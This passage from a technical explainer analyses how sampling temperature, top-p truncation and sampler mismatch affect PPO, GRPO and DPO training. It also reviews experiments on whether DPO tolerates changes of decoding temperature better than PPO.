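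Suppose a policy trained at τ = 0.7 chooses a good token over a bad one 999 times in 1,000 when sampled at that temperature. Sampling at temperature 1 raises the odds to the power 0.7, so 999 to 1 becomes about 126 to 1. The chance that a reply with 50 such choices contains at least one bad token rises from 5% at temperature 0.7 to 33% at temperature 1.

Decoding at a lower temperature has the opposite effect. Halving the temperature squares the odds, to about a million to one. But the most likely replies are not always the best. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a PPO summarisation model did worse as the decoding temperature fell, and suggests this was likely because the model was trained at temperature 1.

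### What goes wrong without the division

If a program samples at temperature τ but computes log-probabilities from the unscaled logits, the log-probabilities describe a different distribution from the one it sampled. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, a 2023 blog post by Huang and colleagues about reproducing OpenAI's first RLHF code, notes that the OpenAI code divides the logits by the sampling temperature before computing log-probabilities. When Huang and colleagues left out the division in an informal test, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse. They give no figures, but a small calculation shows how the mismatch can cause this.

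Each sampled token with a positive advantage raises its own logit and lowers the others. If every sample has the same advantage $A$, the average push on the logits is $A\,(q-\pi)$, where $q$ is the distribution that produced the samples and $\pi$ is the one in the log-probabilities. When the two match, the push is zero, as it should be, since equal advantages contain no information about which token is better. This table uses the earlier example of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, and assumes that the program computes log-probabilities at temperature 1 without truncation:

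| Sampler | Share of samples: A, B, C | Push on A, B, C when every advantage is +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | 0, 0, 0 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 77.1%, 18.5%, 4.4% | +0.106, −0.060, −0.046 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 61.6%, 26.8%, 11.6% | −0.049, +0.023, +0.026 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 73.1%, 26.9%, 0% | +0.066, +0.024, −0.090 |

When the sampling temperature is 0.7 and advantages are positive, the policy becomes more concentrated on token A, even though A earned no more than the other tokens. Negative advantages reverse the sign of every update and flatten the distribution. Errors from an outdated value network therefore push the policy in a consistent direction, whereas they would cancel on average if the distributions matched.

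The KL estimate is wrong too. Suppose the reference model gives each of the three tokens probability 1/3. The policy's KL divergence from it is 0.27 at temperature 1 and 0.45 at temperature 0.7. A program that samples at 0.7 but uses unscaled logits would compute 0.42 on average, which matches neither value, and would base the penalty on that estimate.

The usual check at the first training step doesn't catch this mistake. If the program leaves out the division everywhere, the old and new log-probabilities still match, so the ratio is 1, and the KL divergence from an identical reference model is still 0. A better check compares the probabilities the sampler used with those the training code computes for the same tokens.

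### PPO can't penalise tokens it never samples

Top-p and top-k truncation create a similar mismatch. In the last row of the table, top-p removes token C from every rollout, so no reply containing C receives a score. Even if C leads to bad replies, PPO gets no signal to make it less likely. C can therefore keep its 9% probability through training and appear in the output when someone later samples without truncation.

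C's logit can still move as a side effect of updates to other tokens. When the sampled replies have negative advantages, lowering the logits of A and B makes C more likely, even though there is no evidence that C is better. Reweighting the samples can't solve this, because C has a sampling probability of zero and so never appears in them.

*Stale but Stable* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on slightly outdated samples, describes two remedies. The first is for the training code to store which tokens the sampler kept at each position and apply the same restriction in its softmax. In the example, the sampler and the training code then both give A 73.1% and B 26.9%, which removes the false push. However, C's logit receives no direct gradient, so the trained distribution is the truncated one. The second, simpler remedy is to switch truncation off. The paper's experiments did this and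 sampled at temperature 1, which left a KL divergence of only about 0.001 between the training code's distribution and the sampler's. Huang and colleagues note that OpenAI's original RLHF code also sampled from the full vocabulary.

Some recent projects still have the mismatch. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) surveyed 19 training programs, three inference engines, and 123 technical reports and public recipes. Of the 55 entries that disclosed their training sampler, seven trained with an uncorrected mismatch. One framework, ROLL, had both problems because it sampled with top-p 0.7 and top-k 50 at temperature 0.95 and did not divide the logits by that temperature.

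The same study compared 300-step runs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. When the sampler used a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 512, entropy averaged 3.63 over the last 20 steps. It averaged only 0.54 when the program corrected for that truncation, and 0.69 when top-p was 1.0. If these values are in nats, the usual unit, 3.63 is the entropy of a uniform choice among about 38 tokens, and 0.69 is the entropy of a uniform choice between two. Each setting had only one run, but a gap this large is unlikely to be noise.

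PPO's importance ratios and clipping did little to correct the entropy drift. The run with an entropy of 3.63 already used ratios computed against the truncated distribution. According to *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, these safeguards left 98% of the drift in place after one update and amplified it sevenfold over four. A team that sees entropy climb might lower the learning rate or raise β, when the actual cause is a truncation setting that its program loaded from the model's default generation file.

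### Variety against quality

Even with matching distributions, someone still has to choose τ. Suppose the policy at temperature 1 uses a familiar but wrong approach to a problem 90% of the time and a correct approach 10% of the time. Suppose also that it makes a careless slip on one token in a thousand. This table shows what happens at three rollout temperatures, treating each choice as one between two options:

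| Rollout temperature | Chance that at least one of 8 replies tries the correct approach | Chance of at least one slip in 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 18% | 1% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 63% |
| 1.2 | 70% | 96% |

At a temperature of 0.6, the replies contain few slips, but in four groups out of five they all fail in the same way. The replies in those groups get the same score, so the policy learns nothing from them. At 1.2, the correct approach appears in most groups, but a slip may spoil the reply that uses it and lead to a bad score. The best temperature depends on how long the replies are, whether the model can recover from slips, and how varied its output is to begin with.

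### Experiments on checkable tasks

The following experiments from 2025 and 2026 used GRPO or closely related methods on mathematics, coding and similar tasks where a program checks the answer. None trained on a preference reward, so they are indirect evidence about PPO for chat or summarisation.

The clearest figures come from Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, who trained two Qwen3 base models on mathematics problems. They computed the log-probabilities at the same temperatures they used for sampling. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks:

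| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 22.4% |
| GRPO at 0.6 | 27.7% | 37.6% |
| GRPO at 1.0 | 28.9% | 38.5% |
| GRPO at 1.2 | 29.4% | 39.6% |
| Learned temperature | 30.5% | 40.9% |

Higher temperatures did better for both models, but the difference between 0.6 and 1.2 was only about a tenth of the total gain from training. In the last row, a small added network uses the model's internal state to set the temperature for each token and is trained on the same reward. It improved on the best fixed temperature by little more than one point, so training with any of the three fixed values gave most of the benefit.

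A low temperature did more damage in other teams' experiments. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model at NVIDIA on five kinds of task. They compared rollout temperatures of 0.6 and 1.2 near the start of training and again near the end. Early on, 0.6 made training unstable, and reward and accuracy on competition mathematics problems dropped significantly. The run at 1.2 started with lower rewards but improved steadily and overtook the run at 0.6. The higher temperature was also better late in training. Liu and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the model.

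The model was trained at a temperature of 1.2 but evaluated at 0.6 with top-p 0.95. It did well, so a change of temperature between training and use isn't necessarily harmful. In this case the temperature was lowered, which reduces mistakes from sampling unlikely tokens.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, offer an explanation for why training sometimes fails at low temperatures. They trained Qwen3 models on programming problems and measured diversity as the share of distinct four-token sequences among eight replies to the same prompt. Runs at different temperatures ended with similar diversity, but a run that began below that level kept losing diversity and failed. This could happen at the traditional setting of 0.6. The models trained stably even at 1.8.

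If they are right, the same temperature can be safe for one model and too low for another, depending on how varied the model's replies are at the start. This would help explain why Zhou and colleagues saw only a small loss at 0.6. *EntroPIC* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also used 0.6, with an 8-billion-parameter model. Its GRPO baseline trained for about 1,000 steps before entropy dropped sharply and performance declined.

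Li and colleagues got the best results by training first at a low temperature and then at a high one. The low temperature still has to be above the point where diversity collapses, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the early instability that Liu and colleagues saw at 0.6. Li and colleagues also found that the highest stable temperature rises during training, which is a reason to leave the hotter stage until later. The temperature has to change in separate stages because, in their experiments, changing it continuously for even a few steps could shift diversity in a way that later training didn't reverse. A schedule therefore adds at least two settings, the second temperature and the step at which to switch.

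### A higher temperature doesn't stop entropy collapse

Falling entropy is one of the main symptoms of a failing run, and Liu and colleagues found that raising the rollout temperature only delays the collapse. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *SCOPE-RL*. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ordinary GRPO, entropy fell throughout training at both high and low sampling temperatures.

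One reason may be that the policy can undo the change in temperature. If every logit is multiplied by 1.2, sampling at temperature 1.2 gives the same distribution that the old logits gave at temperature 1. Reliable replies still receive more reward, so training can widen the gaps between logits until the distribution at the new temperature is as concentrated as before. This would also fit Li and colleagues' finding that diversity ended at a similar level whatever the temperature.

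Wang and colleagues did control entropy with temperature by deliberately using the sampler mismatch. For every 4,096 ordinary replies, their method draws 64 more at a temperature between 0.8 and 1.2, keeps only the correct ones, and computes their log-probabilities at temperature 1. The row for temperature 1.2 in the earlier table illustrates the effect. When advantages are positive, the most likely token loses probability and the others gain, so entropy rises. Wang and colleagues found that incorrect replies sampled at a high temperature lowered entropy, and that both effects reversed at low temperatures.

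With this addition, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 51.6% to 54.8%. When Wang and colleagues kept the extra samples but drew them at temperature 1, accuracy was 51.3% and entropy fell to 0.018 by step 350. Correcting for the mismatch also removed the control over entropy. The bias damages training when it affects every sample, but it can evidently be useful when it affects fewer than 2% of them and follows a measured target. That target is another hyperparameter, although all four values they tested gave accuracies between 53.0% and 54.8%.

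The main argument for a temperature of 1.2 is weaker for chat and summarisation, where the reward comes from a model of preferences. A program that checks answers marks a garbled solution as wrong, but a reward model may overrate text unlike its training data, and higher temperatures produce more such text. Most of Huang and colleagues' summarisation runs succeeded at 0.7, close to the temperature at which some reasoning runs failed.

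### DPO inherits a temperature from its data

DPO's loss contains no sampling temperature, although some papers, such as *SP^2DPO* (2026), call β a temperature. The loss as usually written takes its log-probabilities from the unscaled logits, so DPO fits the policy at temperature 1, whatever temperature was used to sample the pairs. It doesn't need the kind of correction PPO needs, because the loss compares two given replies and doesn't average over the policy's own samples.

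The generation temperature still affects which comparisons the data set contains, but it may not be a single number. *DCRM* (2025) describes some preference data sets that pair two replies from the same model and others that pair replies from different models or different people.

In theory, the sampling temperature need not matter for DPO. If annotators choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, DPO's ideal solution is the same for any sampler that can produce every reply. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that this holds only if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Otherwise, the sampler affects the result even with unlimited data.

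Suppose annotators prefer reply A to B 90% of the time, B to C 90% of the time, but A to C only 60% of the time. No set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all three figures, since the first two imply that A should beat C about 99% of the time. DPO therefore fits a compromise that gives the most common comparisons the most weight. Suppose also that β = 1 and the reference model gives the three replies equal probability. If B makes up 90% of the sampled replies and A and C 5% each, the DPO solution makes A about 53 times as likely as C. If B makes up only 10% and A and C 45% each, A is only about twice as likely as C. Lowering the generation temperature shifts the sample toward replies that were already common, so it can change what DPO learns even if the annotators' preferences stay the same.

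Temperature also affects how much a model can learn from a finite set of preference pairs. At a low temperature, two samples from the same model are often nearly identical, so a preference between them teaches the model little. Training on such pairs may even do harm. Razin and colleagues found that pairs with similar internal representations are the most likely to lower the probability of the preferred reply. A high temperature gives clearer differences but more replies that the policy would rarely write in normal use. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that frequent high-quality replies strengthen DPO's gradient signal, so a temperature that makes good replies rare would slow learning.

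*InCo-DPO* (2025) tested this trade-off with a method in which a stronger model writes the first few tokens of a reply and the policy continues from there, by default at a temperature of 0.6. The temperature had very little effect on the average reward of the replies. When it was too low, however, the replies in a pair had similar rewards and the model underfitted. When it was too high, the harm came from the replies becoming less typical of the policy rather than from lower average quality.

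DPO has something like a rollout temperature when developers run it in rounds and use the latest policy to generate new pairs for each round. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) reports experiments with three rounds of this iterative DPO on two small chat models, Gemma2-2b-it and Mistral-7B-it. For Gemma, lowering the temperature improved the final model as long as the temperature stayed above about 0.9. At lower temperatures in this range, the rejected replies were closer in quality to the preferred ones, which made the comparisons harder and more informative. Below about 0.9, the two replies became hard to tell apart and the results got worse.

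The threshold was different for each model. A temperature of 0.6, the default in *InCo-DPO*, would have been well below the useful range for Gemma, although a lower temperature may work if the opening tokens come from a stronger model. Developers can check whether a temperature is too low before training by sampling several replies to each of a few hundred prompts and counting how often replies to the same prompt are nearly identical.

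## Does DPO tolerate changes of decoding temperature better than PPO?

Developers often can't control the temperature at which people run a finished model. Many services let users set it, and they may run the same model at 0.2 for code and at 1 for fiction. Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO is much more robust to changes in temperature than PPO. They compared only one PPO model with one DPO model on one task, and later experiments only partly support this result.

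### The summarisation experiment of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues started with a version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, that had been fine-tuned on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. They trained this SFT model further with DPO and, separately, with PPO. They then sampled summaries from both resulting models at temperatures from 0 to 1 and had GPT-4 compare each one with the human-written summary of the same post.

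At temperature 0, DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO won 57%, its best result. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate fell as low as that of the base GPT-J model, which was prompted without fine-tuning. DPO's win rate fell much less.

A human study checked part of this result. People compared summaries from three models with those that PPO wrote at temperature 0, and GPT-4 judged the same comparisons with two different prompts. The table shows how often each model beat PPO at temperature 0:

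| Model | Temperature | Human responses | Humans | GPT-4, "concise" prompt | GPT-4, "simple" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.25 | 272 | 58% | 54% | 47% |
| SFT | 0.25 | 122 | 43% | 32% | 27% |
| PPO | 1 | 199 | 17% | 12% | 13% |

The last row compares PPO's summaries at temperature 1 with the same model's summaries at temperature 0. People preferred the temperature 1 summaries only 17% of the time, give or take about 5 points, so GPT-4's preferences as a judge can't explain this PPO model's sensitivity to temperature. But the evidence that DPO still performs well at temperature 1 comes from GPT-4 alone, because nobody in the study saw a DPO summary sampled at that temperature.

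DPO's lead at low temperatures is less certain. As a judge, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries when its prompt asked for conciseness, but PPO's when the prompt asked only which summary covered the important points better. Rafailov and colleagues used the prompt that mentioned conciseness for their main results because GPT-4's judgments with it were closer to people's.

The same two policies were also tested on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, at the two temperatures that had worked best on Reddit posts. When the temperature rose from 0 to 0.25, DPO's win rate fell from 36% to 31% and PPO's from 26% to 23%. DPO did better at both temperatures, but its win rate fell slightly more. The temperature range is too narrow for these results to contradict the Reddit result, but they don't support the idea that DPO is generally less sensitive to temperature.

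The dialogue experiments can't show whether DPO tolerates temperature changes better than PPO, because they had no usable PPO model. Rafailov and colleagues tried a public PPO model with 6 billion parameters but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B model. DPO's win rate on dialogue was fairly stable across temperatures during training.

How to interpret the summarisation PPO model's poor result at temperature 1 depends on how the model was trained, and Rafailov and colleagues give few details. They name the starting model and the software library, TRLX, but not the rollout temperature, any top-p or top-k truncation, or the KL coefficient. If the model trained on untruncated samples at temperature 1, it should have improved at that temperature. To do as badly there as an untuned model, it must have failed to raise the reward, or raised a reward that didn't match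 the judgements of people and GPT-4. If it trained at a lower temperature or with truncation, the poor result is much less surprising, because it would not have trained on the unlikely tokens that appear at temperature 1.

### What temperature does to an ideal policy

The formula for the optimal policy shows what temperature would do to a perfectly trained model. Sampling whole replies at temperature $T$ means raising every reply's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1. For the optimal policy this gives

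$$\pi^*_T(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1/T}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta T}\Big)$$

The reward is now divided by $\beta T$, so doubling the temperature weakens the reward's influence as much as doubling $\beta$ would. But temperature also flattens or sharpens the reference model's part of the formula, which $\beta$ doesn't affect.

In a small example, the reference model writes a good reply 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, the good reply's reward is one point higher, and β = 1. The optimal policy then writes the good reply 96.1% of the time. Doubling β would lower this to 93.7%. Doubling the temperature instead would lower it to 83.2%, because it reduces the effect of the reference model's probabilities as well as the effect of the reward.

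Changing β alone after training is possible, but it takes both models. A program can combine them as

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi^*(y\mid x)^{\lambda}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\lambda\, r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

which has the same effect as training with $\beta/\lambda$. With λ = 0.5, the example gives 93.7% again.

These formulas are the same for PPO and DPO. If both methods used the same reference model, reward and β, and both reached the optimum, their win rates would change with temperature in the same way. Any difference in tolerance must come from different settings or from the different ways the two methods fall short of the optimum in practice.

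A difference in β could matter a lot. If two replies are equally likely under the reference model and one has a reward one point higher, this is how often the optimal policy picks the better one:

| β | Temperature 0.25 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.97% | 98.2% | 88.1% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The policy with the lower β is hardly affected, because its probability is so concentrated on high-reward replies that it still favors them strongly at temperature 1. This is an advantage only if the reward is right. If the reward model overrates a bad reply, the low-β policy will write that reply at every temperature.

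These calculations treat a reply as a single choice, but real programs apply the temperature to one token at a time. The results can differ greatly if, for example, a model starts 60% of its replies with "Yes", followed by one of ten equally likely endings, and the other 40% with "No", which has only one possible ending. Each full "Yes" reply has a probability of 6%, so the "No" reply is the most likely one. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to whole replies would raise the share of "No" from 40% to 82%. Applying it token by token lowers the share to 31%, because "Yes" is the more likely first word and the number of possible endings doesn't affect that step. The formula is therefore a guide to how a trained model will behave, but it can be badly wrong when one opening leads to many more endings than another.

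### A better policy can lose more

How much a policy loses at a higher temperature depends heavily on its rare bad replies. Consider two policies that choose among three replies with rewards of 0, 1 and −2:

| Policy and temperature | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward −2 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 1 | 21.3% | 78.6% | 0.1% | 0.784 |
| A at 2 | 33.5% | 64.3% | 2.3% | 0.597 |
| B at 1 | 2.0% | 97.0% | 1.0% | 0.950 |
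| B at 2 | 11.5% | 80.3% | 8.2% | 0.640 |

B has the higher expected reward at both temperatures, but it loses 0.310 when the temperature rises, while A loses 0.187. Most of the difference in losses comes from the worst reply, which grows from 1% to 8.2% of B's output. If B gave that reply a probability of 0.1% at temperature 1 and moved the other 0.9 percentage points to the neutral reply, raising the temperature would reduce its expected reward from 0.968 to 0.777, a loss of 0.191, which is about the same as A's.

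A claim that one method is "more robust" can therefore mean that its win rate falls less as temperature changes, or that its win rate is higher at each temperature. B declines more steeply but is still the better choice at either temperature. The 2023 claim is stronger because DPO had both the higher win rate at temperature 0 and the smaller decline.

It is unclear which algorithm should leave more probability on bad replies. PPO can only lower the probability of tokens that appear in its rollouts, so very rare mistakes mostly remain after training. DPO explicitly penalises rejected replies, but these usually come from a competent model and contain few of the garbled tokens that high temperatures produce. DPO may still suppress such tokens indirectly through the squeezing effect, which moves probability towards tokens that were already likely.

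*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) provides some evidence for this indirect effect. Kim, Bae and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on dialogue, and its average entropy fell from 3.51 after SFT to 2.80 after DPO. A moderate rise in temperature usually does less harm when the distribution is more concentrated. But PPO lowers entropy too, and they had no PPO model to compare. Entropy is also a poor guide to the quality of the few unlikely replies that remain.

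### Later measurements

Three later papers tested DPO at several decoding temperatures, and two of them included PPO. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* covers summarisation and dialogue, and *TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) covers dialogue. The third, by Kim and colleagues, repeated the Reddit task without PPO. The table shows their results beside the original ones. All the dialogue prompts come from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data set (HH).

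| Study and task | Model | Judge and comparison | Temperatures | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, Reddit | GPT-J, 6B | GPT-4, human-written summaries | 0 to 1 | about 61% at 0, fairly stable | 57% at 0, falls to base-model level |
| Rafailov and colleagues, news | the same policies | GPT-4, the data set's summaries | 0, 0.25 | 36%, 31% | 26%, 23% |
| Kim and colleagues, Reddit | GPT-J, 6B | GPT-4, preferred replies | several, including 0.25 | 47.0% at 0.25, worse when hotter | not tested |
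| *Doubly Robust Alignment*, Reddit | Pythia, 1B | GPT-4o-mini, rival methods | 0.25, 0.75, 1 | improves as temperature falls | worsens as temperature falls |
| *Doubly Robust Alignment*, HH | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | GPT-4o-mini, rival methods | 0.25, 0.75, 1 | ahead of PPO throughout | behind DPO throughout |
| Abas and colleagues, HH | unnamed, 7–8B | a language model | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 64.9%, 65.5%, 63.8%, 61.2% | 67.7%, 68.5%, 66.9%, 64.0% |

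The figures from Abas and colleagues are the most direct challenge to the 2023 claim. PPO beat DPO at every temperature, and both methods' win rates fell 3.7 points between 0.3 and 0.9. From their peaks at 0.5, DPO fell 4.3 points and PPO 4.5. The exact tie is partly luck, because with 2,000 test prompts each win rate has a standard error of about one point. A difference of a few points between the two declines could have gone unnoticed, but a collapse to the level of an untuned model could not have.

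The same caution applies to TUR-DPO, the method that Abas and colleagues propose, which gives less weight to preference pairs whose reasoning looks unreliable and adds a reward for well-structured reasoning. It lost 2.2 points over the same range. They present this as greater robustness, but the advantage of 1.5 points over DPO is within the noise.

This paper also warrants some caution. It identifies its two model families only as "Family A" and "Family B", and it says that PPO used a learned reward model and a value network but doesn't report a rollout temperature or KL coefficient. Some of its arithmetic is also wrong. By its own formula, the 48 GPU-hours of DPO training should have produced about 10 kg of carbon dioxide, but it reports 20 kg. This error doesn't affect the win rates, but it makes unexplained numbers elsewhere in the paper harder to trust.

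Abas and colleagues also report that 2 of 10 PPO runs on this task crashed or needed a restart because the KL divergence spiked or the numbers became invalid. A temperature curve includes only runs that produced a usable model, so PPO could tolerate changes in decoding temperature as well as DPO does and still be less reliable to train.

### When a falling win rate doesn't mean worse replies

*Doubly Robust Alignment* attributes PPO's decline at low temperatures to training at temperature 1. This decline may not be a reversal of the 2023 result, because the win rates in this experiment come from comparing the methods with each other, separately at each temperature. Such win rates always average 50%, so one method's win rate can rise only if another's falls. PPO's win rate would therefore fall if lowering the temperature improved DPO's summaries and left PPO's as good as before. The 2023 experiment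 avoided this problem by comparing each method with human-written summaries, which stayed the same at every temperature.

The sample summaries in the paper suggest that something like this happened. Both PPO examples copy whole sentences from the Reddit post almost word for word. Copying makes each next token highly predictable, so changing the temperature would have little effect. One of the DPO examples contains the phrase "finally found an extremely freshie", an error of the kind that sampling at temperature 1 often causes. The judge was also instructed to prefer the shorter summary if it was clear. A long but coherent copy might therefore beat a garbled summary at temperature 1 but lose at 0.25, where DPO makes fewer errors and the copy looks needlessly long. If these few examples are typical, PPO was the less temperature-sensitive method in this experiment, and its win rate fell because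 the competing summaries improved.

The PPO model may also have been weak. It started from a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, the size at which two of Huang and colleagues' four PPO runs failed on the same task. The new experiment tried three KL coefficients and chose the lowest, 0.05. PPO trained at full precision because its value network failed to fit at low precision, which could make the policy collapse. The other methods didn't need full precision. DPO used its library's default settings, so PPO got slightly more tuning, but at a model size where good tuning may not be enough.

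### The same starting model, a different DPO result

Kim and colleagues used the same public SFT model as the 2023 experiment and followed its set-up, so their results are a rough check on the DPO half of the claim. Lower temperatures also worked better in their tests. But their DPO model won only 47.0% of comparisons at temperature 0.25, well below the roughly 61% that Rafailov and colleagues found at temperature 0.

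The two figures aren't strictly comparable because Kim and colleagues compared DPO's summaries with the preferred replies in the data set, while the 2023 experiment used human-written reference summaries. The version of GPT-4 may also have changed. The new study's summarisation win rates at temperature 0.25 are all multiples of half a point, which would fit a test on 200 posts and a standard error of about 3.5 points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain a gap of 14 points, but the different comparison summaries could.

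They also found that changing the loss can shift the results at every temperature. Their method, Bregman preference optimization (BPO), starts from $R=e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the DPO margin. DPO's loss is then $\log(1+R)$. BPO replaces it with other functions that have the same ideal solution but weight the pairs differently on the way there. The version that worked best is

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{R^{1+\lambda}}{s\,(1+\lambda)}-\frac{R^{-\lambda}}{s\,\lambda}$$

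where λ sets how strongly training favours pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin. With $s=4$, a pair starts with a weight of one half, the same as in DPO. By the time the margin reaches 2, DPO's weight has fallen to 0.12. With λ = 0.5, BPO's has risen to 0.69, so training keeps pushing the two replies apart.

BPO won 61.0% of comparisons at a temperature of 0.25, 14 points more than DPO with the same starting model, β, learning rate and batch size. It also led DPO at every other temperature tested. In 2023, DPO led PPO by only 4 points at temperature 0. Changing how one loss weights its pairs can therefore matter more than choosing between PPO and DPO, so a single model trained with each can't represent the two algorithms.

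### Which explanations fit?

Differences in rollout temperature could explain the 2023 result. If that PPO model was trained at a low temperature or with truncated sampling, it would do well at temperature 0 and badly at 1, as it did. They explain the results in *Doubly Robust Alignment* less well. If training at temperature 1 made PPO worse at low temperatures, it should have done so on dialogue too, but there the methods ranked the same at all three temperatures. Liu and colleagues also showed with a reasoning model that decoding below the training temperature isn't always harmful.

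A difference in β is a poor explanation for the 2023 result. Rafailov and colleagues trained DPO with β = 0.5 on this task, five times their usual value. According to the formula, a high β should make a policy more sensitive to temperature, yet DPO was more stable than PPO. PPO's β could have been even higher relative to the scale of its rewards, but a very high β would only have kept the policy close to the SFT model. That would explain PPO's fall to the level of the base model only if the SFT model falls just as far at temperature 1.

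β could still explain why DPO itself does well at high temperatures in some experiments and badly in others, because the best value depends on the data, as the small-gap and large-gap results that Fan and colleagues cite show. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, observed this dependence with Pythia models on HH and designed a method around it. The method adjusts β for each batch:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}}=\big[1+\alpha\,(\bar M-M_0)\big]\,\beta_0$$

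Here $\bar M$ is the batch's average margin, $M_0$ is a running average of earlier margins, and α sets the size of the adjustment. With $\beta_0=0.1$ and α = 0.5, a batch whose margin is 0.4 above the running average gets a β of 0.12, so batches that are easier to rank get a more cautious update. *β-DPO* also filters out pairs with extreme margins, since these may be mislabelled or uninformative.

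Because decoding at temperature $T$ roughly multiplies β by $T$, the best decoding temperature should depend on the data too. A DPO model trained with a β too low for its preference pairs may benefit from a somewhat higher temperature, while one trained with a β too high may need a lower one. Two teams using the same DPO loss and β on different data could therefore reach opposite conclusions about temperature.

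The best-fitting explanation for PPO's 2023 collapse is a tail of unlikely, bad replies. At temperature 0, unlikely tokens never appear, so the model can look nearly as good as DPO. At temperature 1, they appear at their full probability, and each one can spoil the rest of a summary. This also explains how the model's temperature 1 summaries could lose so badly to its own temperature 0 summaries in the human study. It is compatible with the rollout-temperature explanation, because training on cooler or truncated samples can leave such a tail in place. Nobody has measured the tail of that PPO model, though. If it is the cause, sampling at temperature 1 with top-p should restore much of the lost quality.

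It is also plausible that the PPO baseline was weak. The dialogue PPO model that Rafailov and colleagues tried was no better than an untuned one, and the PPO model of Abas and colleagues, which beat DPO, declined no faster than DPO did. But a weak model should be weak at every temperature, and the summarisation PPO model won 57% of comparisons at temperature 0, so weakness alone can't explain the pattern. Training that improved the model's most likely replies but not its unlikely ones could explain it.

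Differences in task and temperature range explain only part of the conflict. Abas and colleagues stopped at 0.9, so they would have missed a collapse that happened only at 1. But the probability of unlikely tokens rises smoothly with temperature, so a model that collapses at 1 should already perform badly at 0.9. Their dialogue replies are also longer, averaging 75 tokens against 28 in their own summarisation data, which gives more chances for errors. If PPO were inherently fragile at high temperatures, the problem should have been at least as clear in dialogue as in summarisation.

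The 2023 measurement probably describes its two models accurately, but the later results give little reason to attribute the difference to PPO and DPO in general. The difference most likely comes from how that PPO model sampled its rollouts and how much probability it left on bad continuations. Testing this would take two PPO runs that differ only in rollout temperature, each decoded across the whole temperature range and compared with the same fixed set of replies, and none of these four studies did that.

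## Which method does better when both are tuned?

"PPO beats DPO" can mean that PPO's best configuration scores higher than DPO's best, that a typical PPO configuration scores higher than a typical DPO configuration, or that PPO needs fewer resources to reach a given score. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose six configurations of method A score 58, 59, 60, 60, 61 and 62, and six of method B score 30, 45, 57, 61, 64 and 66. B has the higher best score, but A has the higher median, 60 against 59. If a team needs a score of at least 58, any of A's configurations will do, but only three of B's will.

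Most published comparisons report only the best configuration of each method, often after searches of different sizes.

### DPO's lead on film reviews

In the first comparison, DPO's best score was higher than PPO's. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on film reviews, then trained it to continue the opening of a review in a positive tone. They used a sentiment classifier both to label the preference pairs and as the true reward, so they could measure how well each method optimised its objective. Their 22 runs covered several methods, with KL targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12 for PPO and β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 for DPO. Every 100 steps, they measured the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference model.

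DPO earned a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's score. The closed-form optimum gives the highest reward possible at each KL divergence, so a well-optimised PPO policy trained on that score would have matched or beaten DPO's. These PPO runs therefore fell short of the optimum, and errors in a reward model can't be the reason.

PPO also got more tuning than DPO in this experiment. Rafailov and colleagues normalised PPO's rewards and adjusted further hyperparameters, while they varied only β for DPO. But the task suited DPO, because the pairs were newly generated continuations and a single classifier labelled them, so annotators could not disagree.

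### Replies that the preference data don't cover

Later studies reversed the ranking. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found that PPO did better than DPO on dialogue, safety and code. They argue that tuning can't fully remove one of DPO's weaknesses, because its loss doesn't restrict replies outside the preference data.

Their theorem compares the policies that each method could reach with perfect optimisation. Any policy that exactly optimises a reward model fitted to the data also minimises the DPO loss on the same data. The reverse isn't true, as an example with three possible replies shows. The data contain one comparison, in which reply 1 beats reply 2:

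| Policy | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| PPO's solution | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| One possible DPO solution | 10% | 0% | 90% |

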